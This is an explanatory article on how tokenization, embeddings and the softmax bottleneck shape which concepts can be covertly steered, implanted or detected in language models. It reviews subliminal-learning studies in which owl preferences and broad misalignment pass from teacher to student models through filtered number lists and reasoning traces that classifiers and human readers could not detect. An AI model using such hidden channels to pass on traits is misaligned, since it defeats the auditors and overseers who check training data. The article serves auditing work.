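# How tokenization affects which concepts can be covertly manipulated in language models

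## Tokens, embeddings and indirect channels

Language models read and write text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word and that each have their own number in the model's vocabulary. A concept such as "owl" or "deception" reaches the model as one or more tokens, which may be common or rare in the text that the model learned from. Since 2025, researchers have shown that people can change how a model treats a concept through indirect channels, which don't name the concept. For example, they can train the model on lists of numbers produced by another model that was instructed to love owls. The way a concept's name splits into tokens seems to help an auditor predict how well some of these channels work on that concept, but it hardly matters for others. Judging the evidence requires some knowledge of how vocabularies are built and how models score tokens.

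### Building a vocabulary

The usual way to split text into tokens is byte-pair encoding, which began as a data-compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that translation systems could handle words that were not in their training data. The procedure starts with single characters and an end-of-word symbol. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting to choose, and the final vocabulary size is that number plus the number of starting symbols.

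Sennrich and his co-authors supply a toy sample of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" stand side by side nine times, and no pair is more frequent, so "es" becomes the first new symbol. Then "es" and "t" meet nine times and give "est", which next absorbs the end-of-word mark. After that come "lo" and "low", at seven occurrences each, and then the pieces of "newest". Ten merges leave the four words like this:

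| Word | Occurrences | Pieces after ten merges |
|---|---|---|
| newest | 6 | newest |
| low | 5 | low |
| widest | 3 | wi, d, est |
| lower | 2 | low, e, r, end mark |

Frequent words usually become single tokens because the pairs inside them are repeatedly the most common and so get merged. Rare words stay split into pieces, many of which also appear in more common words. But frequency and token count are only loosely related. "Lowest" never occurs in the sample, yet the learned merges would split it into two pieces, "low" and "est", while "lower", which does occur, is split into four.

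Real vocabularies are much larger. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists 32,000 entries for Llama 2, 50,257 for GPT-2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. Developers usually learn the merges separately from the model and on a smaller body of text, so a string can get its own token and then rarely appear in the model's training data, which is how most glitch tokens arise. One concept may have several entries, because a capital letter, a plural ending or a leading space makes a different token. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found 43 single-token spellings of ten animals in a small model's vocabulary.

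### From a hidden state to a next word

When a model reads a token, it looks up a vector for it, the token's embedding. The layers of the network then turn the embeddings of the whole text so far into another vector, the hidden state, from which the model has to predict what comes next. For this it holds one more vector per vocabulary entry, the output row. Multiplying the hidden state with an output row, number by number, and adding up the products gives that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

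p(i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_v))

where v is the size of the vocabulary. GPT-2 and Gemma use a single table both for embeddings and for output rows, while Llama 3 keeps two, so that a token can in principle be well trained as input and badly trained as output. A name made of several tokens has no output row of its own. The model has to produce the pieces one after another, and the probability of the name is the product of the probabilities at each step.

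A hidden state's width, the number of entries it has, is far smaller than the vocabulary. For *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) built test models on the Llama 3 design with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152, or twelve tokens per dimension. With so few dimensions, the tokens' output rows can't all point in unrelated directions, so a change to the hidden state that moves one token's logit also moves others.

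A vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of width two are enough to show the effect. Give "owl" the output row (1, 0), the number "087" the row (0.8, 0.6) and "cat" the row (−0.6, 0.8). A hidden state of (0, 0) makes all three equally likely. Now push the hidden state two units in the direction of "owl":

| Token | Output row | Probability at (0, 0) | Logit at (2, 0) | Probability at (2, 0) |
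|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 0) | 33% | 2.0 | 58% |
| 087 | (0.8, 0.6) | 33% | 1.6 | 39% |
| cat | (−0.6, 0.8) | 33% | −1.2 | 2% |

The probability of "owl" has risen, as intended, but so has that of "087", because the two tokens' rows lie close together. Researchers call this kind of link token entanglement.

With three tokens, the hidden state (−0.26, −1.81) also gives "owl" 58%, but it splits the remainder evenly between the other two. This is possible because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and a hidden state of two numbers can set the two independent differences among three logits. A fourth token generally rules this out, because four probabilities have three independent ratios and two numbers can't set all three freely. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, illustrate the most restrictive case,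 a hidden state of a single number with three tokens, where the model can only move along one line through the space of possible distributions.

This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) contains the original proof that if the true log-probabilities of a language vary in more independent directions than the width allows, the model's distribution is wrong in at least one context, whatever its parameters. However, Godey and Artzi prove that a width of two is enough for a model to give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any precision, with a vocabulary of any size. The errors must then fall among the other tokens, which are the ones of interest for covert influence.

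The output layer is also a bottleneck during training, when gradients flow back from the logits into the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the gradient's norm is lost at this layer across GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, and that what remains is only weakly aligned with the original gradient. The rest of the model therefore receives a heavily compressed version of the gradient for any one token.

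### Distillation and steering vectors

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Its two forms differ in what information the student receives, which matters a great deal for tokens.

In hard-label distillation, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it. If the teacher gives "4" a probability of 50%, "6" a probability of 30% and "owl" one in a million at some position, and "4" is drawn, the student's loss there is −log of the probability it gave to "4". The loss includes no other information about the teacher's probabilities at that position, although thousands of draws together give a rough picture of them. In soft-label distillation, the student trains on the teacher's full list of probabilities, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The teacher's probability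 for "owl" then directly affects the training of the student's output row for that token at every position, even if the training text never mentions animals.

Tang and colleagues used both forms. In their soft-label version the student itself continues ordinary passages of text and the teacher only scores each step, so the teacher never writes a word of the training data. (Some authors draw the line elsewhere: *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) separates token-level distillation, which matches the next-token distribution step by step, from sequence-level distillation, which treats the whole output as the thing to transfer.)

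A steering vector changes behaviour without any training. To make one, researchers run a model with and without a trait, record its internal activations at some layer, and subtract one average from the other. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, for instance, a 2026 study of persona vectors, the two sets of responses come from a prompt to answer like a strategic planner and a prompt not to plan. While the model generates text, one then adds the vector to the activations at each step:

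new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

with α setting the strength. The push of (2, 0) in the toy example was steering of a crude kind. For animals, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes vectors built from mean-centred activation differences over a set of 55 animals. Nothing in either recipe refers to how the tokenizer spells the trait, so any influence of token count on steering has to come in by a less direct path.

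### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, combined these pieces in the experiment that most later work builds on. They turned a model into a teacher with a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The prompt began "You love owls. You think about owls all the time" and then asked the model to let this love influence its answers. Next, they asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, a task unrelated to owls. A typical request gives five three-digit numbers and asks for up to ten more, as a comma-separated list with no other text. A typical reply starts 654, 823, 571.

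In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran the standard recipe from the original code. The teacher writes 30,000 replies, a filter removes any that contain anything besides numbers in the requested format, and the experimenter keeps 10,000 of the rest. The student starts as a fresh copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, and trains on the requests and the replies that were kept. A control student trains on numbers that the same model wrote without any instruction about animals. Both students then answer about fifty differently worded questions about their favourite animal, each many times.

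The student had acquired the teacher's preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues obtained the same result with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's press release for that version, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher.

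Misalignment also passed from teacher to student this way, which is why the work has drawn attention. Training on insecure code had made the teacher broadly harmful. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data, but the students still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They also trained a student on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, keeping only traces that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. That student became misaligned too, while the controls did not. Neither language models used as classifiers nor the researchers reading the data could reliably spot the trait.

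### Which animals failed

Results were consistent on OpenAI's models but not on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the original experiments on Qwen2.5-7B found transfer only for cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the published version of the experiments on that model with ten animals, which did not include cat or penguin. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved eagles, pandas or phoenixes named that animal more often than the control did, but when the teacher loved elephants, dogs or tigers, they named it less often. Almost nothing transferred on Ministral 8B, another open model.

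Name frequency alone doesn't explain which animals transfer, since dog is among the most common animal names in English. A pattern in the animals' tokens is even harder to establish because the list changes with the training setup. Most of these students are trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets how many independent directions the change can take. Nief and colleagues found that eagle transferred weakly at the original rank of 8 but strongly at 64, while dolphin stayed flat at every rank they tried.

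The system prompt matters even more. With Qwen's default prompt during training and testing, cat reached 39% at rank 8 and wolf 21%. When Nief and colleagues changed the prompt to one that introduces the model as ChatGPT, wolf rose to 98% and cat fell below 1%. The tokens for "cat" and "wolf" were the same throughout, so token properties alone can't explain why one sentence in the prompt reversed the order.

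Transfer sometimes fails because of poor tuning. After tuning the learning rate separately for each rank, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that transfer fell almost steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 for all four animals they tested. Nief and colleagues had concluded that transfer peaks at a middle rank and vanishes when training changes all the weights, but Feng, Springer and colleagues traced that peak to a learning rate that did not suit every rank. With the same 25,800 examples, a student with a rank-1 addition named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With much more data, transfer also occurred when all the weights were trained.

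Other failures are in the scoring, so an animal that looks immune may have transferred without being counted. The usual test checks whether the answer contains the target word. Nief and colleagues note that students of a teacher model that prefers wolves often answer "wolverine", which this test misses. Many of the student models in Feng's experiments replied "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the target animal in everyday answers such as short stories. In van der Weijden's reproduction, the share of Qwen's replies that named any animal in the requested form fell from about 99% to about 50% after training on a teacher's numbers.

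Which animals transfer best also depends on the type of data that carries the preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a GPT-4.1 nano student trained on unrelated text paraphrased by a teacher with a favourite animal. Dolphin, which had not transferred to Qwen through numbers, gained the most, at 19 percentage points over a neutral teacher. Eagle gained 11 points, elephant and wolf gained between 2 and 3 each, and owl's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Dog again failed to transfer. The kind of concept also matters. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that politicians transferred more strongly than animals. On Qwen, mentions of Trump rose from about 0.06% in the control student to about 78%.

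### Does the student need the same base model?

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. The *Nature* press release says "mainly" instead of "only". Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not affect a Qwen2.5 student, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. A theorem in the paper supports this pattern by showing that if teacher and student start from the same initial weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher.

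Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teachers that differed from them in initial weights, training data order, the data itself, size or architecture. They found some transfer in every case, but it was much weaker than when student and teacher shared a base. Among the Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student, and the median gain among these was 35 percentage points. Where both initial weights and data order differed, 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A result about a concept in one model is therefore poor evidence about another model, even when the two share a tokenizer, as these did.

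### Other channels, and what "exposed" means

Feng and colleagues describe two further channels. In phantom transfer, the biased teacher answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems related to the favoured subject, such as the United Kingdom. In logit-linear selection, the experimenter uses the teacher only to select training data from an existing set of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. The experimenter measures how far the biasing prompt shifts the teacher towards the preferred answer in each pair, and trains the student on the pairs with the largest shift. Subliminal prompting skips training and instead puts a seemingly unrelated token into the prompt to make a model favour a concept.

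A concept can be exposed to steering, implanting or detection. Exposure to steering is how far a vector of a given strength moves the model's behaviour towards the concept. Exposure to implanting is how much of a trait a student model picks up from training data that never names it. Exposure to detection is how likely an auditor is to notice the manipulation, from the data or from the finished model.

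The traits that can be steered, passed to a student model, and detected overlap only in part. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that traits that respond well to a steering vector also tend to pass well to students, but Tang could no longer detect that link after controlling for how strongly the teacher held the preference. Detection can also fail when a trait has been successfully implanted. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from neutral ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50. Phantom transfer is easier to detect because its answers keep faint traces of the preference, which human readers and language-model judges can often find.

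Tokens probably matter differently for steering, implanting and detecting a concept. Soft-label training can directly adjust the output row of a single-token name, whereas a number sequence contains no spelling of the concept. A word filter works only if it lists every spelling. Whether token count, frequency and training level predict how exposed a concept is should therefore be treated as a separate question for steering, implanting and detection.

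## Recording a concept's token count and frequency

Before experimenting on a concept, an assessor can record how the model's tokenizer splits the concept's name and estimate how often that name appeared in the training data. Both have more than one value because one concept has several spellings. The two properties also tend to be correlated, which makes it hard to tell which one explains a result.

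### Listing the spellings

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the same word gets different tokens in mid-sentence and at the start of a line. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, give the example of "to be or not to be", where cl100k, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, uses two different tokens for "to". A word can have six forms when capitalization is included, since "the", "The" and "THE" can each appear with or without a leading space. cl100k stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as single tokens. These words have 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 of them have all six.

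A word can split into a different number of tokens depending on whether it has a leading space. In cl100k, 5,178 words are a single token in one form and two or more in the other. For example, "together" is one token with a leading space, but without the space it becomes "to" and "gether", whose vectors are unrelated to the whole-word token's vector.

Plurals add further entries. Ten animal names have 80 spellings when written in singular and plural, lower case and capitalised, and with and without a space. Tang and colleagues found that only 43 of these were single tokens, so the tokenizer must split the other 37.

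A useful inventory starts with those eight forms and adds the name in capitals, close synonyms and the name in other languages. Models use foreign names too. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) told a model to be angry, asked it for a list of numbers and blocked all digits. Its output included the Chinese characters for "hatred" and "enemy".

Each form should have its own line in the record, because models treat the forms as related but not identical. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) counted vocabulary entries that differ only in spacing, capitals or a plural ending. These made up from 35% of the vocabulary in Llama 2 to 46% in Claude 2.1. To see how well a model connects such forms, the researchers gave every token in a small vocabulary an exact duplicate and chose between the two copies at random throughout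 training. The copies ended up with similar embeddings, especially for frequent tokens. After fine-tuning on text with only the first copies, a model did equally well on text with the second.

Real spellings are less interchangeable than that. When Schäfer and colleagues merged natural pairs such as "now" and "Now" into one entry, the language models got worse, so the difference between them must carry some information. An effect measured on "owl" will probably carry over to "Owl" to some degree, but the assessor has to check how far.

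### The token that begins an answer

The inventory needs a mark beside the token that would begin the model's answer in the planned test. Tang and colleagues used prompts such as "My favorite animal is the", which a model naturally continues with a space and a lower-case singular noun. A chat model that replies in one word may instead begin with a capital letter and no space, and the tokenizer may split that form differently.

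If a concept's name splits into several tokens, the first token is only a fragment, which may begin many other words. In cl100k, for example, "together" without a leading space starts with the token "to", so measuring only the first token would give the probability of "to". *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) avoided this problem for numbers by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in order. In Velmurugan's data, dividing that sum by the number of tokens to correct for length produced a correlation that came only from mixing numbers of different lengths. The first token is still worth recording, since Kim and Choi found that their method of fine-tuning a preference for an animal into a model acted on the first token of the animal's name.

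### Why a count belongs to a tokenizer

The table shows some splits that Tang and colleagues, Land and Meister, and Velmurugan report. An underscore stands for a leading space.

| Text | Tokenizer | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| _elephant | Pythia | _elephant | 1 |
| _together | cl100k | _together | 1 |
| together | cl100k | to, gether | 2 |
| 087 | Llama 3.1 | 087 | 1 |
| 087 | Qwen3 | 0, 8, 7 | 3 |

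Llama 3.1 has 1,110 number tokens, one for every string of one, two or three digits (10 + 100 + 1,000). Qwen3 has only the ten single-digit tokens and writes longer numbers one digit at a time. Testing for a link between "owl" and the token "087" therefore makes sense in Llama 3.1 but has no direct counterpart in Qwen3.

The assessor should run every spelling of a brand name or a safety-related word such as "deception" through the tokenizer of the exact model under study, because how familiar a word looks is an unreliable guide to how it is tokenized. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers contain a token for "davidjl", the name of a Reddit user, as Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*.

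The number of forms also depends on the tokenizer's design. Land and Meister propose a tokenizer that writes word boundaries and capitals as separate codes, so that "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can share an entry, which would make the inventory of spellings much shorter. They took the idea from attempts to reverse-engineer the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models.

### Estimating frequency from text and from merges

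The most direct way to estimate frequency is to count the name in the training data, which is possible for the few models whose developers publish that data. The OLMo models were trained on a public corpus called Dolma, and GPT-J and Pythia on one called the Pile. The search tool *What's in My Big Data?* counts terms in both. For models with secret training data, the count has to come from an open sample of the web instead. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of internet text and provides a website where anyone can count exact strings.

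Searching for an exact string can miscount a concept, however. A search for "owl" also finds "bowl" and "knowledge", and a search for "Phoenix" finds the city as well as the bird. Searching for "owl" with a space on each side excludes the longer words, but it also misses "owls" and any "owl" followed by a comma. Each form needs its own count, so the inventory of spellings is useful here too.

The order of a tokenizer's merges also gives a clue to how frequent a token is, and it is often public when the training data is not. The most frequent pairs merge first, so in *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the merge list to infer what kinds of text a tokenizer was trained on. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that its training data contained a lot of computer code. Tong and colleagues trained their own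 tokenizers on web pages and found that token frequency falls roughly as a power of the merge's position in the list, although they could fit this relationship only past about the 9,800th merge. A name that became a token early was probably common in the tokenizer's training data.

Merge order is only a rough proxy for frequency. Some early merges create tokens that mainly serve as parts of longer ones. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy sample, every "lo" becomes part of "low", so the finished tokenizer never uses "lo" on that text. Merge order also reflects the text used to train the tokenizer, which, according to *Train It and Forget It* (2025), often correlates with the model's training data but need not match it. In an extreme case, Hayase and colleagues note that Llama 3's first 100,000 merges are copied from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so an early position in that list is evidence about OpenAI's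 text but little evidence about Meta's.

### Frequency and linear representations

Frequency could matter for steering because a steering vector only works if some direction in the model's activations corresponds to the concept. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) investigates when such directions form, using facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" and "France has Paris as its capital".

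For each of about two dozen relations, they took the model's hidden state s for the subject at a middle layer and its final hidden state o, from which it predicts the object. They then approximated everything the network does between the two by a single linear map:

o ≈ W s + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. To test the map, they used it to edit one subject's representation so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that worked.

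The score depended strongly on how often subject and object appeared together in the training text. In the OLMo models, the correlation with this co-occurrence count was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object. Once the pairs in a relation co-occurred often enough on average, the score was reliably above 0.9:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
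|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Merullo and colleagues found that the thresholds for the OLMo models held at every stage of training they checked. Some relations reached a high score with fewer co-occurrences, so a linear representation can be expected above the threshold but may also exist below it.

The edits are a form of steering, so the results suggest fairly directly that, for facts, frequent pairs are easier to steer with a simple linear change. The edits can fail even when the model knows the fact. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the edits worked in only 44% of cases. These stars and constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. An assessor who finds that a model can talk sensibly about a rare concept can't conclude that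 a clean direction for it exists.

It is less clear how this applies to a preference such as loving owls. By analogy, how often "owl" occurs near words of affection would be a better guide than the plain count of "owl". But Merullo and colleagues tested factual relations, and the correlation fell to 0.42 when they added eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin. This may be because co-occurrence is a poorer measure of how often a text expresses such a relation. They did not test persona vectors or training on unrelated data, and did not separate the effect of frequency from that of token count. They make no causal claim, as that would require retraining models with altered frequencies.

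### Estimating frequency from the model itself

Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression on OLMo-7B to predict a term's frequency from the quality of the linear maps and the model's probabilities for the correct answers. For objects in relations that the regression had not seen, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. On GPT-J, which was trained on different data, it was that accurate 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression on probabilities and accuracy alone and 31% for always guessing the average.

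Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, but the regression predicted 5,826 occurrences when given the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 when given the fact that she was Prince Harry's. It predicted nearly a million occurrences for the constellation Boötes instead of 2,817. The method also needs a concept that is part of a factual relation, so it suits a capital city better than a trait like deception.

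A simpler option is to measure the probability the model assigns to the name in a test prompt. This baseline is worth recording because it can affect measured links between tokens, but it is a poor substitute for frequency. On Tang's favourite-animal prompts, baseline probabilities in the untuned Pythia-160M models ranged from 0.11% to 1.24%. These probabilities reflect how often people call an animal their favourite as well as how often they mention it.

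### Separating token count from frequency

Suppose that an assessor finds that one-token names are easier to manipulate than split ones. The cause could be the token count, but it could also be frequency, because tokenizers merge what is common. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, put the connection into a simple model. A string t enters the vocabulary V exactly when its frequency in the tokenizer's training text C reaches a threshold θ, which depends on the size of the vocabulary:

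t ∈ V ⇔ freq_C(t) ≥ θ

If this were literally true and the threshold were 1,000 occurrences, every one-token name would occur at least 1,000 times and every split name fewer than 1,000. A split name could then never have the same frequency as a one-token name, so researchers could not isolate the effect of token count by comparing names of equal frequency. Jain and colleagues call the rule an idealisation, since each merge changes which merges are possible next. Real tokenizers follow it less strictly, so some of these comparisons are possible.

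An experiment's choice of concepts can make it impossible to separate the effects of token count and frequency. Tang and colleagues began with 98 animals, 46 of which were single tokens in Pythia's tokenizer. They ranked those 46 by how readily the untuned models named them and picked dog, cat, rabbit, pig, lion and elephant from near the top. This suited their aim of amplifying preferences that every model could already express. But their results cover only names that are both single tokens and popular answers, so they can't show which property matters.

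In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of tokenization from that of frequency for one outcome, the probability that a model gives to a string in ordinary text. A byte-pair vocabulary is a ranked list that developers cut off at a round number. Strings just above and just below the cutoff are about equally common, so a sudden jump in probability there must come from the string having its own token. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare students who barely passed an exam with those who barely failed.

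Lesci and colleagues built a vocabulary of 320,000 entries, kept only the first 32,000 and trained language models with the shortened version. They then took the 5,000 or so strings around the cutoff and fitted

average log-probability = α + β × rank + ψ × (1 if the string has its own token, otherwise 0)

where β absorbs the gradual decline with rank and ψ is the jump. Theory gives two reference points for ψ. A perfect model would give a string the same probability however the tokenizer splits it, so ψ would be zero. An untrained model that treats all 32,000 tokens as equally likely gives a one-token string a probability of 1/32,000 and a two-token string 1/32,000², a gap of about 10.4 in natural logarithms.

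Trained models fell in between. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and the estimate for the same strings without their own tokens was −10.60. Having its own token therefore made a string about 17 times as probable, a log-probability gap of 2.88. The gap was around 1, or a factor of about 2.7, in models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, so it may not disappear in larger models. In the smallest model, the gap shrank quickly over the first 2,000 training steps and then slowly grew, so longer training did not remove it. The probabilities of strings without their own token also varied more from one context to the next.

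These are averages for strings near the cutoff, in small models trained on English text. They show that token count by itself affects how probable a name is before anyone tries to manipulate it. Lesci and colleagues did not test whether it also affects how far someone can shift that probability.

Auditors can't easily repeat the design on a released model, because developers rarely publish the strings that would have come next in the ranking. Lesci and colleagues trained their own models because even the developers of Pythia and OLMo had not published these strings. Comparing two forms of one word, such as "together" with and without the space before it, keeps the meaning constant, but the split form is normally also rarer. Comparing the same string in two tokenizers also means comparing two different models. Velmurugan acknowledges this limit for Llama and Qwen.

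The most practical approach is to count candidate names in an open corpus and pair one-token names with names of similar frequency that are split into several tokens. Llama 3 may be a good model to try this on because most of its tokenizer's merges come from OpenAI, so whether a name is one token depends less on how often it occurs in Llama 3's own training data.

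## Checking how well a token was trained

A name can have its own token that was barely trained in the model, because the tokenizer and the model learned from different text. After recording a name's spellings and estimating its frequency, an assessor should therefore check in the model itself how well each single-token spelling was trained. The methods for this were developed to find glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically.

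### How glitch tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens by accident while clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. Most clusters contained words of related meaning. But when they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, the same few strings kept appearing whatever the cluster was about, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these strings were also among the closest to the centre of all 50,257 embeddings.

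When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A GPT-3 model answered similar requests with evasions, unrelated words or insults such as "You're a jerk". The researchers then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them.

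They classed about 133 of the 374 tokens as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused ones are often parts of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". "ysics" hardly ever appeared on its own in the training data, but nothing suggests that the model has a poor grasp of physics.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the tokenizer on text scraped from the web and then trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. Many of the strings look like leftovers from online shops, game logs and Reddit. For example, GPT-4 garbled the Reddit user name "davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The name may have become a token because of 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting, according to *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023). Even a single document can contain enough repetition to add tokens to the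 vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to one file of solutions to a word game, using the tokenizer training data that the model's developers had published.

Models that share a tokenizer provide good evidence for this explanation. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 badly trained tokens in GPT-2 XL, but 200 in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer and was trained on different text. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The developers of GPT-NeoX trained both its tokenizer and the model on the Pile, and it has only 10 such tokens. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with other training data and has nearly 180.

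Merging can also produce bad tokens by leaving behind fragments, like "lo" in the earlier toy sample. For example, " TheNitrome" hardly ever occurs except as part of " TheNitromeFan".

### Sorting the vocabulary and measuring the vectors

Land and Bartolo's test has three steps and needs access to the model's weights. They first convert each token number into text and tokenize that text again. If this produces a different number, ordinary text never produces the token, and they set it aside as unreachable. Over 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models fall into this group. They also set aside tokens that contain only some of the bytes of a character, since building test prompts around them automatically is hard.

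The next step is to look for signs of poor training in the model's vectors. The output rows and the embeddings need different measures because training changes them differently.

A model scores every token at every training step, so every output row changes, including the rows of tokens that never occur. In the simplest form of gradient descent, with a learning rate η and a hidden state h, the row w_i of a token that is not the correct next token changes by

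Δw_i = −η × p(i) × h

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token. The row of a token that is never correct can only move away from the hidden states that occur in training. All such rows drift in roughly the same direction, which allows the model to give these tokens very low logits.

To find that direction, Land and Bartolo take a set R of tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholder entries, and average their output rows:

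u = (1 / |R|) × Σ w_i, for all i in R

They then compute the cosine distance of every row from this average:

d_i = 1 − (w_i · u) / (‖w_i‖ × ‖u‖)

A distance near 0 means a token's row points in nearly the same direction as those of the unused tokens. Suppose u is (0, −1). The row for "owl" in the earlier example, (1, 0), is at a right angle to u, so its distance is 1. A token with the row (0.1, −0.5) has a distance of about 0.02, so it is suspect.

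An embedding, by contrast, receives a gradient only when its token appears in the text. Without weight decay, the embedding of a token that never appears stays at its starting value, which is typically small. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and the embedding then shrinks towards zero. The second indicator is therefore the length of the embedding, ‖e_i‖, which requires no list of unused tokens.

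This doesn't work for models such as GPT-2 and Gemma that have tied embeddings, meaning they use one table for both embeddings and output rows. In these models, each training step changes a token's vector through the output side even when the token is absent from the text, so Land and Bartolo use the cosine distance instead. Tying may also explain why Rumbelow and Watkins, who discovered glitch tokens, found them close to the centre of the embeddings in GPT-J, which has two tables, while in GPT-2 XL, which has one, they tended to be as far from it as possible.

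How weight decay is applied also affects whether an embedding's length shows how well its token was trained. The first version of OLMo applied none to its embeddings, so their length was uninformative and Land and Bartolo had to use the output rows. Version 1.7 did apply it, and its unused tokens have embeddings of almost zero length. In Pythia, weight decay affects only the weights used in each training step, so unused embeddings don't shrink to zero, although a short embedding is still a good sign of poor training.

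### Confirming the suspects

A low score doesn't always mean a token was poorly trained, so the last step is to prompt the model. Land and Bartolo take the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores and build repetitive prompts for each that would make any normal token a very likely continuation. If the token's probability never reaches 1%, they count it as confirmed under-trained.

The procedure was checked on OLMo 1.7, where each token's frequency in the training data was known. Prompting the model with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed that 191 were under-trained, and 175 of these were among the 993 the procedure had ranked as most suspicious. Testing only those 993, about 2% of the vocabulary, would have found 92% of the confirmed tokens.

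The indicators also correlated strongly with training counts across ten orders of magnitude, well beyond the rarest tokens. They therefore give an assessor another way to estimate the frequency of a one-token name when the training data is secret. They only rank tokens within one model, and the ranking is reliable only if the assumptions about weight decay and weight tying hold. They can't estimate the frequency of a name split into several tokens, because the vectors of "to" and "gether" reflect how often each piece occurred, not how often the two occurred together.

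The table shows some of Land and Bartolo's results.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens prompted | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
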